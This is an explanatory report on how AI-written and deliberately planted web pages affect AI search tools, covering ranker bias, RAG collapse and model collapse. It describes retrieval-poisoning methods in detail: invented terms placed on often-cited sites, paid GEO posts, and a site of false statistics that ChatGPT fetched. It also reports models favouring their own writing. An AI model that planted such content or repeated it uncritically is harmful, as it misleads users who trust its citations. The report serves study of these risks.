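The vectors show a similar overlap. The researchers averaged the difference between the vectors of relevant passages and other passages, then the difference between those of AI passages and their human-written counterparts. The two averages pointed in related directions, so a passage that moves in the "AI" direction also moves some way in the "relevant" direction. Removing this component from the vectors reduced the bias, which is good evidence that the component contributes to it.

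Perplexity alone accounts for at most about a thousandth of the variation in the ranker's scores. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, its correlation with the score was between −0.021 and −0.033. An effect this small could still decide the order of two passages with the same meaning, because they score almost equally on everything else, but it would rarely lift an irrelevant page above a relevant one.

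The preference for machine-written pages could grow. When Xion and Nejdl trained rankers on AI-written passages, the rankers developed a pronounced preference for AI text. A search company that trains its next ranker on today's web may unintentionally produce some of the same effect, though nobody has reported this in a working search engine.

### Ten web pages and twenty synthetic ones

Content farms write new pages to suit a query, rather than a machine version of each human passage. Yu and colleagues tested how such pages compete with the ones a search engine already returns. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-5-nano, a cheap model, then wrote 20 more pages per question, each combining a random selection of the ten real pages into a new article.

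The researchers added the synthetic pages to the pool one at a time, and a ranker chose the top ten pages from the whole pool. GPT-5-nano answered the question from those ten pages and cited its sources. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, then compared the answer with the reference answer in MS MARCO.

| Synthetic pages added to the ten real ones | Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, language model ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model ranker |
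|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

Converting the shares to odds gives the advantage of a synthetic page:

advantage = [top-ten share / (1 − top-ten share)] / [pool share / (1 − pool share)]

When the pool held ten real and ten synthetic pages, synthetic pages made up 68% of BM25's top ten, so each was about 2.1 times as likely as a real page to get in. With twenty synthetic pages, they outnumbered real ones 2 to 1 in the pool and about 4.2 to 1 in the top ten, which again gives a ratio of 2.1. With five, the ratio was only 1.5, but it couldn't have exceeded 2, because five of the ten real pages would have filled the remaining places even if every synthetic page had got in.

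The answering model increased the share of synthetic pages slightly further, from 81% of BM25's top ten to 87% of the citations. The same model had written those pages, and models may favour their own text.

Answers stayed about as accurate as before because the synthetic pages were often correct. GPT-5-mini classified 67% of them as containing the right answer, compared with 52% of the real pages. This difference also explains part of why the synthetic pages were picked more often, since a ranker choosing at random among correct pages would favour them by about 1.3 to 1. The rest of the advantage probably comes from their close fit to the query.

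The sources became less independent. By the end, a typical top ten held two real pages and eight articles assembled from the same ten originals. An agent that compared them would find much agreement but very little extra evidence. Yu and colleagues call this "deceptively healthy" because a company that monitored only the accuracy of answers wouldn't notice a problem.

### The same ranker with misleading pages

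In the second half of the experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the real pages, then swapped correct names and numbers for plausible wrong ones. The language model ranker kept nearly all of these pages out of the top ten. BM25 gave them 14% of the top ten places when they made up a third of the pool, 24% when they made up half and 19% when they made up two thirds.

By the same formula, though, BM25 put the misleading pages at a disadvantage. A misleading page was about a third as likely as a real one to reach the top ten at the first two levels, and about an eighth as likely at the last. The advantage of 2.1 had gone, even though the writing model and the ranker were the same as before. BM25 can't check facts, so the difference must lie in the words. Only the accurate pages borrowed their words from articles that already ranked in Google's top ten, so BM25 evidently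 wasn't rewarding machine writing as such.

The small fall in accuracy with BM25 is weak evidence at best, because with 1,000 questions each accuracy figure typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance alone.

The 2.1 figure shouldn't be applied to the live web. Each synthetic page was written by a model that had been given the exact question and the results the page would compete against, which a content farm can't count on having. The rankers also had no information about links or reputation, and nothing removed near-copies. Some of the "real" pages may have been AI-written too, since they came from an ordinary Google search.

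A rough check suggests that these things matter. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of web pages contain AI text. If search engines favored those pages by a factor of 2.1, they would make up about 40% of search results. But in Allaham and Diakopoulos' audit of four assistants, only 16% of the readable pages were AI-written. Although the two studies used different detectors and counted different pages, real search engines seem to give AI-written pages a much smaller advantage, or none.

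### Generative engine optimisation

Some site owners write or place pages so that AI systems will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). A gym in Calderwick that states its prices clearly at the top of its page is doing GEO, and this helps an agent answer correctly. A gym that pays an agency to post praise under a dozen unrelated names is also doing GEO, but this makes one interested party look like several independent ones.

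In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13 companies that sell such services, eight for the Chinese market and five for the English one. Advertised starting prices in the English market ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. Most of the companies offered to monitor AI answers and write content. A few also offered to spread posts across several sites (three according to the paper's text, six according to its table). The survey relied on the sellers' own advertising and didn't test whether customers get what they pay for.

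The researchers also asked ten AI search tools (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services) 120 questions in March 2026 and recorded 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of the citations from DeepSeek, the least concentrated tool, and 70.8% of those from Baidu's Wenxin. Ownership also seems to affect which sites a tool cites. Wenxin cited sites belonging to Baidu in 24.4% of cases, almost 14 times as often as the other tools did. The pattern was similar for ByteDance's Doubao and its parent company's sites.

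On average, ordinary users could publish on eight of the ten sites each tool cited most. Anyone who posts on one of these sites benefits from its standing with the tool, much as the buyer of an old newspaper's web address benefits from the newspaper's. But a frequently cited site can hold both excellent and poor pages, so the count doesn't show how many of the citations were bad.

### Questions that few pages answer

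A page's rank also depends on the pages it competes with. A data void is a question that few or no reliable pages answer. If only six pages on the web mention a subject, all six can reach the top ten whatever their quality, so an advantage of 2.1 makes no difference.

An invented word creates the most complete data void. In a collection of a million pages, a word found on only one has an IDF (BM25's rarity weight) of about 13.4, so that page will outrank nearly everything else for queries that use the word. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tests this with terms such as "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones", for which the researchers made up a definition. The danger is that someone spreads such a term and people ask an assistant what it means when the only pages available come from whoever invented it.

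The same paper treats breaking news as a second kind of void. A real event gives people a reason to search before reporters have published much. One invented detail was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. No newspaper would print a denial of something so odd, so a search would find the false claim and nothing to contradict it.

Voids also occur by accident. In February 2025 a Google AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, according to *New sources of inaccuracy*, an essay in Harvard's Misinformation Review. There are presumably few serious articles on whether bees power computers, so the system probably had little else to retrieve.

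A test with an invented eye disease shows that chatbots can accept even an obvious fake under these conditions. In 2024 the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström posted two fake papers about the disease. One of them stated that it was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked Starfleet Academy. Within weeks, ThePrint reports, Microsoft's Copilot called the disease an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Perplexity said that it affected one person in 90,000. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* adds that some scientists cited the papers, evidently without reading them. Because no genuine account of the disease existed, the chatbots weren't choosing fluent machine text over a human alternative.

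### An invented concept, cited within a week

Liu and colleagues ran a more systematic version in April 2026. They chose three topics and posted an article about each on nine public sites that the ten tools often cited. ChatGPT drafted the articles and the researchers edited them. Each contained invented names or numbers so that the team could recognise its material in an answer.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post within seven days | Answers citing a post, from a tool's first citation onwards | Answers repeating an invented detail, from the same day |
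|---|---|---|---|
| An invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol" | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| An invented split keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages in the last two columns overstate the posts' success, because the researchers started counting for each tool only on the day it first cited a post. Over the full week, across all tools and topics, 17.5% of answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

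The two weaker topics suggest that an invented name isn't enough, and that the question must also be one other pages can't answer. Thousands of people have already written about AI and programming jobs, so nine more articles had plenty of competition. The keyboard was invented, like the engineering concept, but the researchers asked about it the way a shopper would, and pages about real keyboards can answer that kind of question. Liu and colleagues are more cautious about the cause, because the topics also differed in subject and in the kind of question.

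The tools also differed. DeepSeek cited none of the posts. Alibaba's Qwen ignored the invented concept but cited posts on the other two topics. All four English-language tools cited the concept, but only Perplexity cited the posts about programmers, and none cited those about the keyboard. Southern (2026) writes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that the other topics "mostly didn't land".

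That is fair for the main test, but less so for a follow-up with ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show. Each subject had three posts, and nine of the ten had at least one post cited within a week. The exception was a scented storage box. The tools searched for something else, apparently because its name was confusing. In the follow-up, 32% of the answers cited a post, and 29% repeated an invented detail.

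The site a page appeared on mattered a great deal. For five little-known travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a site the tools often cited and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five cases, the article on the often-cited site showed up in answers first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any tool picked one up, and 40 posts on a blog the researchers hosted themselves got no citations in a week. This suggests that having a new web address is a bigger obstacle for a content farm than AI detectors are.

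The researchers deleted the posts after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept on day 15.

The team also paid a GEO seller to promote another harmless invention, a research topic called PedoSAT. For $14, the seller published 13 posts in under half an hour. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated some of the invented terms. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competing pages, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed on questions people actually ask.

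These tests show that machine-drafted pages can get into AI answers quickly and cheaply when they have little competition. None of the tests included human-written posts for comparison, so those might have done just as well. Language models may simply make it affordable to fill thousands of voids.

### 50,000 pages of made-up statistics

In March 2026, Metehan Yesilyurt, who works for Peec AI, a company that sells generative engine optimization (GEO) services, bought a new web address for an experiment and had GPT-4.1 write about 50,000 pages of statistics in a single day. The pages covered subjects such as social media and online shopping for 200 countries, and he later added 15,000 list articles. The whole site cost about $50, according to *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article that carries a notice of AI assistance. In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée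 du bac à sable* (Yesilyurt, 2026), he calls every figure deliberately false, though it would be more exact to call them unchecked, since a few may be right by chance.

Google indexed nearly all the pages within a week, but two of its updates soon afterwards sharply cut the site's visibility. Cornelißen reports that most pages now appear in search results between 5 and 20 times, but doesn't say over what period. ChatGPT's fetcher, meanwhile, opened pages on the site about 72,000 times in 30 days.

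Yesilyurt describes those 72,000 fetches as ChatGPT answering real people's questions, but a fetch shows only that the program requested a page. The model may then have cited the page, used it without a citation, or not used it. One question can also cause several fetches. However, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that AI search agents share fetched pages across accounts, so a single fetch may serve several people. The number of answers that used the site could therefore be well below 72,000 or above it.

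| What Yesilyurt measured | Amount | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches by ChatGPT-User | About 72,000 in 30 days | The program requested a page |
| Visits arriving from ChatGPT | Over 10,000 since March | Someone followed a link |
| Other domains linking to the site | Over 330 | The site had entered other people's pages |

The visits are better evidence of citation, because people generally need to see a link before clicking it. If the visits were spread evenly over the seven months, there was about one for every 50 fetches. That ratio isn't a citation rate either, since most people who see a citation don't click on it.

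ChatGPT also fetched each page little more than once a month on average. This is what one would expect from a site that answers thousands of narrow questions with few other sources. Few organisations publish social media figures for every country, and a page whose title names the country and the subject will match such a question almost perfectly. The site may have had no competition for many of its questions, and the total is large only because there were so many pages. But the reports don't identify which pages ChatGPT opened, so a few popular ones may account for most of the fetches.

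The figures suggest that a site can lose most of its visibility in Google and still reach ChatGPT regularly. Liu and colleagues' blog, which got no citations, is weak evidence against this because they watched it for only a week and asked about only five destinations. The figures don't quite support the broader conclusion that Google has good defences and ChatGPT has none, because impressions and fetches measure different things and Yesilyurt didn't test Perplexity, Gemini or Google's own AI answers.

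According to Yesilyurt, the figures have since appeared in an academic article, an investment note from Qatar's largest financial group and an Indian business publication. Shopify and DHL are among the companies that link to the site. He doesn't identify the article or the note, and the measurements come from accounts that outsiders can't inspect. His employer also benefits if companies believe that publishing statistics gets them cited. The site is still online and now has a notice explaining what it is.

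## What happens when agents' answers are published and read again?

In simulations, a model that reads pages written from its own earlier answers usually comes to give much the same answer every time. Druck and Smith found this in 79.6% of 1,528 runs and named it RAG collapse. It happens without retraining the model, and a single such page was sometimes enough to start it. Nobody has shown the whole cycle narrowing answers on the live web, but journalists have documented parts of it, including chatbots that cite an AI-written encyclopedia.

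### From an answer to a page and back

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the best cafés in Calderwick. The loop then has five steps:

1. The assistant retrieves some pages and writes an answer that names five cafés.
2. Someone has a model expand the answer into an article and publishes it.
3. A search engine adds the article to its index.
4. Another person asks about cafés, and a ranker places the article among the top results.
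5. The assistant reads the article alongside the older pages and writes a new answer, which can become another article.

The loop stops if any step fails. Most answers are probably never published, and an article on an obscure site may never rank well enough for an agent to read it.

The loop can narrow answers even if every page is accurate. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question gets different answers. If the assistant mentions the Lantern Café in two answers out of ten, an article based on one answer has an 80% chance of leaving it out. The next answers will then draw on one more page that doesn't mention it.

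Druck and Smith compare this to rolling a die ten times and then reweighting it to match the results. The chance that a particular number never comes up is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, and the chance that at least one of the six never comes up is about 73%. After reweighting, a missing number can never come up again. On the web, the Lantern Café could still reappear, because the older pages about it usually stay online.

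### The older loop on Wikipedia

A similar loop has long troubled Wikipedia, and the web comic xkcd named it "citogenesis". Someone adds an unsourced claim to an article, say that the Mill Lane pool opened in 1931. A reporter copies the date without mentioning Wikipedia. An editor then cites the reporter's story as the source for the date, which now looks verified although nobody checked it.

The Wikipedia loop needs a careless reporter and a trusting editor, whereas software can carry out every step of the agent loop. The Wikipedia loop is also easier to trace, because the public edit history shows that the claim is older than the news story. An assistant's answer usually sits in a private chat, and an article written from it may not show where it came from. Correcting the Wikipedia entry removes the claim from its most visible place, but correcting an assistant's answer does not change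 the articles that people have already made from earlier ones.

### Ten answers about Twitch

Druck and Smith asked GPT-5.2 "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" ten times, giving it the same web pages each time. All ten answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. The researchers then asked the model to expand one of its answers into an article and told it not to change the answer. They replaced one of the original pages with this article, asked the question ten more times, and repeated the process.

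By the fifth round, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja, whom the model had often mentioned at first, was in none. The answers stayed this uniform for the rest of the simulation.

Nine runs of the question ended with different sets of streamers, so chance helped decide which names remained. The final list therefore shouldn't be read as a considered consensus. Someone who saw only the ten identical answers at the end of one run couldn't tell that chance had played a part.

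### 1,528 simulations

The researchers ran the process on 1,019 questions, using three designs. They use the term "self-authored reference" for a page that a model wrote from its own earlier answer. In Replace All, self-authored references replace every original page after the first round. In Replace One, a self-authored reference replaces one original page in each round, as in the Twitch example. In Search, the original pages stay in a pool that gains one self-authored reference per round, and a search tool picks the ten passages that best match the question.

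The questions were largely those of the researchers' citation audit: mostly comparisons, with some requests for general advice. For comparisons, they counted a run as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same things. For general advice, GPT-5.2 compared ten pairs of answers, and the run counted as collapsed if it judged every pair to be paraphrases. Combining the published results for each design gives:

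| Design | Rounds | Runs | Already collapsed in round 1 | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 10 | 158 | 13% | 89% |
| Replace One | 20 | 368 | 7% | 87% |
| Search | 30 | 1,002 | 8% | 75% |

Round 1 used only the original pages, so about 8% of all runs had uniform answers before the loop began. In a control without self-authored pages, answers varied only as much as random sampling would predict.

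Collapse often began very early. In the second round of Replace One, when GPT-5.2 Chat had written only one in every five to ten pages, it collapsed on 22.8% of comparison questions. Replacing every page raised that figure only to 28.7%.

The effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. In Replace One, 94% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75% of runs with Gemini 3 Pro ended in collapse, compared with 91% for GPT-5.2 Chat, although the questions and starting pages differed somewhat. Druck and Smith tested the other two designs, including Search, the most realistic, only on versions of GPT-5.2, which account for 86% of all runs.

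Collapse was less likely for questions whose first answers were long and named many different things. Things that few of the first answers mentioned usually dropped out, but between 7% and 10% of the things named in all ten first answers had also gone by the end. One was the video game *Half-Life*, in a run about the best games of all time.

### Do models prefer their own pages?

The early collapses suggest that self-authored pages have an unusually strong influence. To measure that influence, Druck and Smith looked at citations in the second round of Replace One, where the new page competed with the remaining originals. The model cited self-authored pages 38.9% of the time. It cited other AI-written pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4%, so AI writing alone made little difference.

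Differences in measured quality explain only a small part of the gap in citation rates between self-authored pages and originals. GPT-5.2 scored every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as relevance, accuracy and organisation. The self-authored pages scored higher on most of them, with the largest lead in answering the question directly. But among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited the self-authored ones 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%. After adjustment for all eight scores, self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate, compared with roughly 30 before adjustment.

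Druck and Smith suspect self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing over that of people or other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use this definition in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, where they tested self-preference on news summaries. Models they trained to recognise their own summaries more accurately also favoured those summaries more strongly. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who had written each summary.

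But overlap in content could also explain the remaining 26 points. A self-authored page is based on an answer that had already combined the original pages, so it covers much of what the next answer will say, and the model can cite it for many of its sentences. The eight scores rate each page separately and don't directly measure this overlap. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model cites these pages because of their content or their style. They suggest adding a page that gives a different answer, or one written by another model.

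An older experiment gives some support to the explanation based on content. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reword human passages while keeping the facts. When the models then answered questions from a human passage and a reworded one, they showed little preference for their own wording. When only the human passage was correct, GPT-3.5 used it about 70% of the time.

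The result changed when the models wrote passages from a question and its answer. GPT-3.5 chose these tailored passages 86% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on another. Llama 2 chose them only 38% and 57% of the time, so the effect isn't universal. The test also used just 100 passages. Still, a self-authored reference is also written to answer one particular question, and that close fit may explain much of why models choose it.

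*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models often rated their own answers higher because those answers were better. But when a capable model had made a mistake, it was especially likely to favour its wrong answer.

How far the problem could spread depends on its cause. If the model selects pages because their style resembles its own, the danger comes mainly from pages based on its own answers. If it selects them because they closely fit the question, an article that Claude wrote for the same question could also narrow ChatGPT's answers.

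### What the simulations leave out

Druck and Smith added no new human-written pages during a run. In the Search design, a pool that began with ten pages would be about three quarters written by the agent itself by the thirtieth round. On the real web, people also add reviews, news reports and forum posts, and some of these would mention a new streamer or a café that had dropped out of the agent's answers.

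Every run also assumes that someone publishes the article and a search engine indexes it. In two of the designs, the model is then certain to read it. The simulated articles follow the model's answer closely and address the exact question the model will get again. In practice, people word their questions in many ways, and a blogger who knows Calderwick might add a café to the list.

The study's questions have no single right answer, so the results don't show how often the loop would spread false facts. Varied answers are useful for "best restaurants", but for the date a pool reopens, ten identical correct answers would be ideal. Even for restaurants, losing some variety could be an improvement if the names that disappeared were poor suggestions, which the study didn't check.

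The 79.6% may also be slightly high. To save money, the researchers stopped a run in the largest experiment once all the answer pairs they compared had matched for four rounds in a row. They counted that run as collapsed, even though its answers might have become more varied again later.

Both researchers work for the search agency Graphite, which benefits when companies worry about disappearing from AI answers. But they published their raw data and avoided some settings that made collapse faster, such as feeding the model its unedited answers instead of articles. They also say they haven't proved that RAG collapse is already happening.

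Their starting data suggest that it isn't yet widespread for this kind of question. GPTZero classed 38.9% of the original pages as AI-written or mixed (the citation rate is the same by coincidence), but GPT-5.2 Chat gave uniform answers to only 2% to 3% of comparison questions in the first round. Some of those pages may have been self-authored, but there is no way to identify them.

### A loop with new human pages

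A small calculation shows how much difference new human pages make. Suppose 100 human-written pages cover a subject. Ten more appear in each round, four of them written from AI answers. After n rounds, the share written from AI answers is:

share of pages = 4n / (100 + 10n)

After ten rounds, AI pages make up 40 of the 200 pages, or 20%. Their odds are 40 to 160, or 0.25. If a ranker multiplies those odds by 2.1, the factor found in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, they become 0.525 among search results, a share of about 34%. The table compares this with a web that gains four AI pages each round but no human ones.

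| Rounds | Share of pages, with new human pages | Share of results | Share of pages, without new human pages | Share of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 24% | 17% | 30% |
| 10 | 20% | 34% | 29% | 46% |
| 50 | 33% | 51% | 67% | 81% |
| Limit | 40% | 58% | 100% | 100% |

New human pages limit the loop but don't stop it. If six are added for every four AI pages, the AI share of all pages can never exceed 40%, though the ranker can raise the AI share of results to as much as 58%. Without new human pages, both shares approach 100%.

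The factor of 2.1 is probably too high for real search engines. With no ranking advantage, pages made from agents' answers would be 20% of results after ten rounds, the same as their share of all pages. An agent that read ten results would still typically find two of them. That wouldn't necessarily cause collapse, because the two might come from different models' answers to different questions.

### Wrong answers that become harder to correct

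Two years earlier, *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of loop with questions that do have right answers. Five models answered 200 questions from each of four test collections. The researchers added these answers to the human-written documents in the search index, and the models answered again using what the search returned. The team ran ten rounds with various rankers. The title comes from a theory that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep quiet, which makes it seem even rarer.

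At first, the machine-written texts improved the search. On one collection, the keyword formula BM25 returned a text containing the right answer in its top five results for 62.5% of questions. After the models added answers from memory, this rose to 82.0%.

By the tenth round, human-written texts made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. This is largely a result of the study's design. If five models each add one text per question per round, ten rounds produce 50 texts about every question, enough to fill all 50 places.

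The models' overall accuracy barely changed, but the search became less likely to return a right answer in its top five results. In the tenth round, nearly all the texts retrieved for correctly answered questions contained the right answer, compared with almost none for wrongly answered ones. The models' earlier wrong answers had become evidence for new ones, while human-written texts with the right answer fell further down the rankings. Eventually, fewer than 1% of answers switched between right and wrong in each round.

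Average accuracy does not show this change because the number of wrong answers stays the same. Each wrong answer becomes harder to correct, however, because the page that could correct it no longer reaches the model. The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones might ignore more of the bad evidence or search again.

### Several models sharing one web

Different companies' models can also become more alike by reading each other's answers. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared collection of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. In each of 60 rounds, the models read a random half of the collection and each added one sentence about the future of Bitcoin.

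In the first round, Llama's answer mentioned a price of around $30,000 and the Federal Reserve, and DeepSeek's named PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla. By the last round, all three models predicted "continued" or "growing" mainstream adoption and listed almost the same influences and risks, and their answers no longer included the names or the price. A measure of the distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5.

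The models converged even though they read posts at random, so convergence did not require a biased ranker or a preference for certain results. But the experiment tested only one question, and the collection grew from 20 human posts to 200 posts, 90% of them machine-written, with no new human posts added. Wang and colleagues describe the convergence as neither good nor bad in itself, because its value depends on what people use the answers for.

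### Knowledge collapse

If people come to rely on such answers, their own knowledge could narrow too. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and a growing belief that the neglected information isn't worth seeking. For example, an old book may still be in an archive but have little effect because nobody thinks it's worth looking for.

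Peterson's simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 simulated people can pay full price to learn something from anywhere on the curve, pay less for an AI version that covers only the middle, or learn nothing. Their 100 most recent findings make up public knowledge. The distance between public knowledge, p, and the true curve, q, is:

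H = √(½ ∫ (√p − √q)² dx)

The distance is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't overlap at all. After nine generations, it was 0.09 when AI was no cheaper than traditional learning, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount. Peterson reports that the 20% discount led to results 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount, and the 50% discount 3.2 times further, but the published distances imply about 4.4 times for the 50% discount.

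These numbers come from a model that nobody has calibrated against real life. Peterson assumes that AI leaves out rare ideas and then calculates the consequences. The narrowing gets worse over time only if each new generation takes what its predecessors knew as the full range of knowledge. Otherwise, public knowledge loses some rare ideas and then stabilises. People can also offset part of the loss if they quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable and seek it out.

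*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* uses an economic model to describe another route. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. If an agent does the work for them, they may get good advice while shared knowledge stops growing. In the café example, fewer people would try new cafés and write about them, which would push the web towards the right-hand columns of the table above. However, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this result depends on how much effort people give up when AI helps them, which the first paper doesn't measure.

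The best available measurements show models' answers becoming more varied so far. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, collected 70 million claims from 27 models' answers on 155 topics and grouped those with the same meaning. They measured variety as the effective number of different claims:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Four equally common claims give a score of 4, but if one makes up 97% and the others 1% each, the score is about 1.2. In most model families released from late 2022 to 2025, newer versions scored higher. Letting models read search results generally increased variety further, but every system still offered less variety than the top 40 Google results.

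This is evidence against the idea that AI answers are steadily narrowing, but it isn't a direct test of the loop. The researchers retrieved their web pages on a single day, 1 January 2026, so they couldn't see whether those pages were becoming more alike. Searching also helped more with topics about the United States than with topics about some other countries, because the search results for the US topics were more diverse.

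A narrow set of answers wouldn't prove there was a loop either. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often repeat a few standard answers when many others would be valid. To detect RAG collapse, researchers would have to track answers to the same questions over time and show that pages made from earlier answers caused the change.

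### Cases on the live web

The clearest documented case involves Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Soon after its launch, the British historian Sir Richard Evans found problems with his entry's account of his career, according to The Guardian's *In Grok we don’t trust*. The newspaper later asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and its answers cited Grokipedia nine times. Some of the questions were about Evans, the pay of Iran's Basij paramilitary force and the ownership of an Iranian foundation, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*.

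*Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that ChatGPT repeated discredited claims about Evans. Grokipedia appeared in answers on obscure subjects but not on better-known ones, which fits the pattern of data voids.

In this case, Grokipedia's AI system published errors and ChatGPT repeated them with a citation. The reports document only part of the loop, because they don't show that anyone published ChatGPT's answer or that Grokipedia or another assistant then used it. This also isn't self-preference, because ChatGPT was citing text from a competitor's system.

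beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes The Verge's finding that Google's AI products, Perplexity and Microsoft's assistant also cite Grokipedia, though it remained a minor source overall. Claude cites it too, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*.

Grokipedia can also make one source look like two. PolitiFact found entries that were nearly identical to Wikipedia's but had wrong or missing references, which makes the copy harder to trace back to the original evidence.

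Some of the errors began with people. The researcher Renée DiResta found that Grokipedia's original entry about her included the claim that her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she says that the claim was false and that a witness had already put it into the Congressional record through written testimony. This is close to the old Wikipedia loop, because an official document made the claim look better supported and an AI-written encyclopedia then became another place to find it.

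Yesilyurt's site of made-up statistics comes closest to a complete loop, because ChatGPT opened its pages and, by his account, other publications repeated the figures. But he had the pages made as an experiment, not from ChatGPT's answers, and it isn't clear from the published accounts whether those publications found the figures through ChatGPT, a search engine or the site itself.

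## Does this text damage the models trained on it?

No published study seems to show that AI-written web pages have made a released model worse overall. In experiments where each model trains only on the previous model's output, the models get worse, but developers don't train models that way. Many developers also train on text they had a model write for that purpose, which can speed up training. Unselected web pages are riskier because they can contain errors and planted claims, and developers' filters catch only some of them.

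### Nine generations of a small model

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. This produced an artificial collection of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They repeated the process for nine generations.

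When the researchers gave the original model a passage about medieval church towers, it continued with more church architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced.

The average damage was smaller than the jackrabbit example suggests. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an earlier version of Shumailov's study, the models' perplexity on real text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov's team kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

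Beam search, the method used to generate the text, may also have sped up the decline. It looks for the most probable continuation, which puts unusual wording at a disadvantage. Chatbots normally pick words with some randomness, which preserves more variety.

### How rare things disappear

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error. The main one is that each generation of models learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's output, so rare things can be missing by chance. The other two are that a model may be too simple to represent the data, and that training may not find the best version of the model.

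The die in Druck and Smith's comparison loses numbers in the same way, because a number that doesn't come up in a round can never return. After enough rounds of rolling and reweighting, only one number is left. This takes about 17 rounds on average with ten rolls each, and about 1,800 rounds with 1,000 rolls each.

Total collapse would therefore be extremely slow with a training set the size of the web. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate from a similar mathematical model that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. But rare things can disappear much sooner. If one page in 1,000 mentions a fact, a random sample of 1,000 pages has a 37% chance of leaving it out. The sample is practically certain to include a fact that appears on half the pages.

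### Replacing old data or adding to it

The die loses faces for good because each round discards the earlier results. On the web, old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear, and developers keep copies of what they have collected. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations. They used linear regression, a method simple enough for them to calculate the error exactly. If each new model trains only on its predecessor's output, the error after n rounds is:

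error when replacing = c × n

If the new data joins all the earlier data instead, the error is:

error when accumulating = c × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

The constant c is σ²d / (T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the random noise in the data, d is the number of input variables, and T is the number of examples added per round. The sum in the second formula stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) however many rounds there are. This is because the data added in round i makes up only 1/i of the training set at that point, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error.

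The accumulating models also train on more data, which could explain why they do better. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this with a third version, in which the training set grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, much more slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of c.

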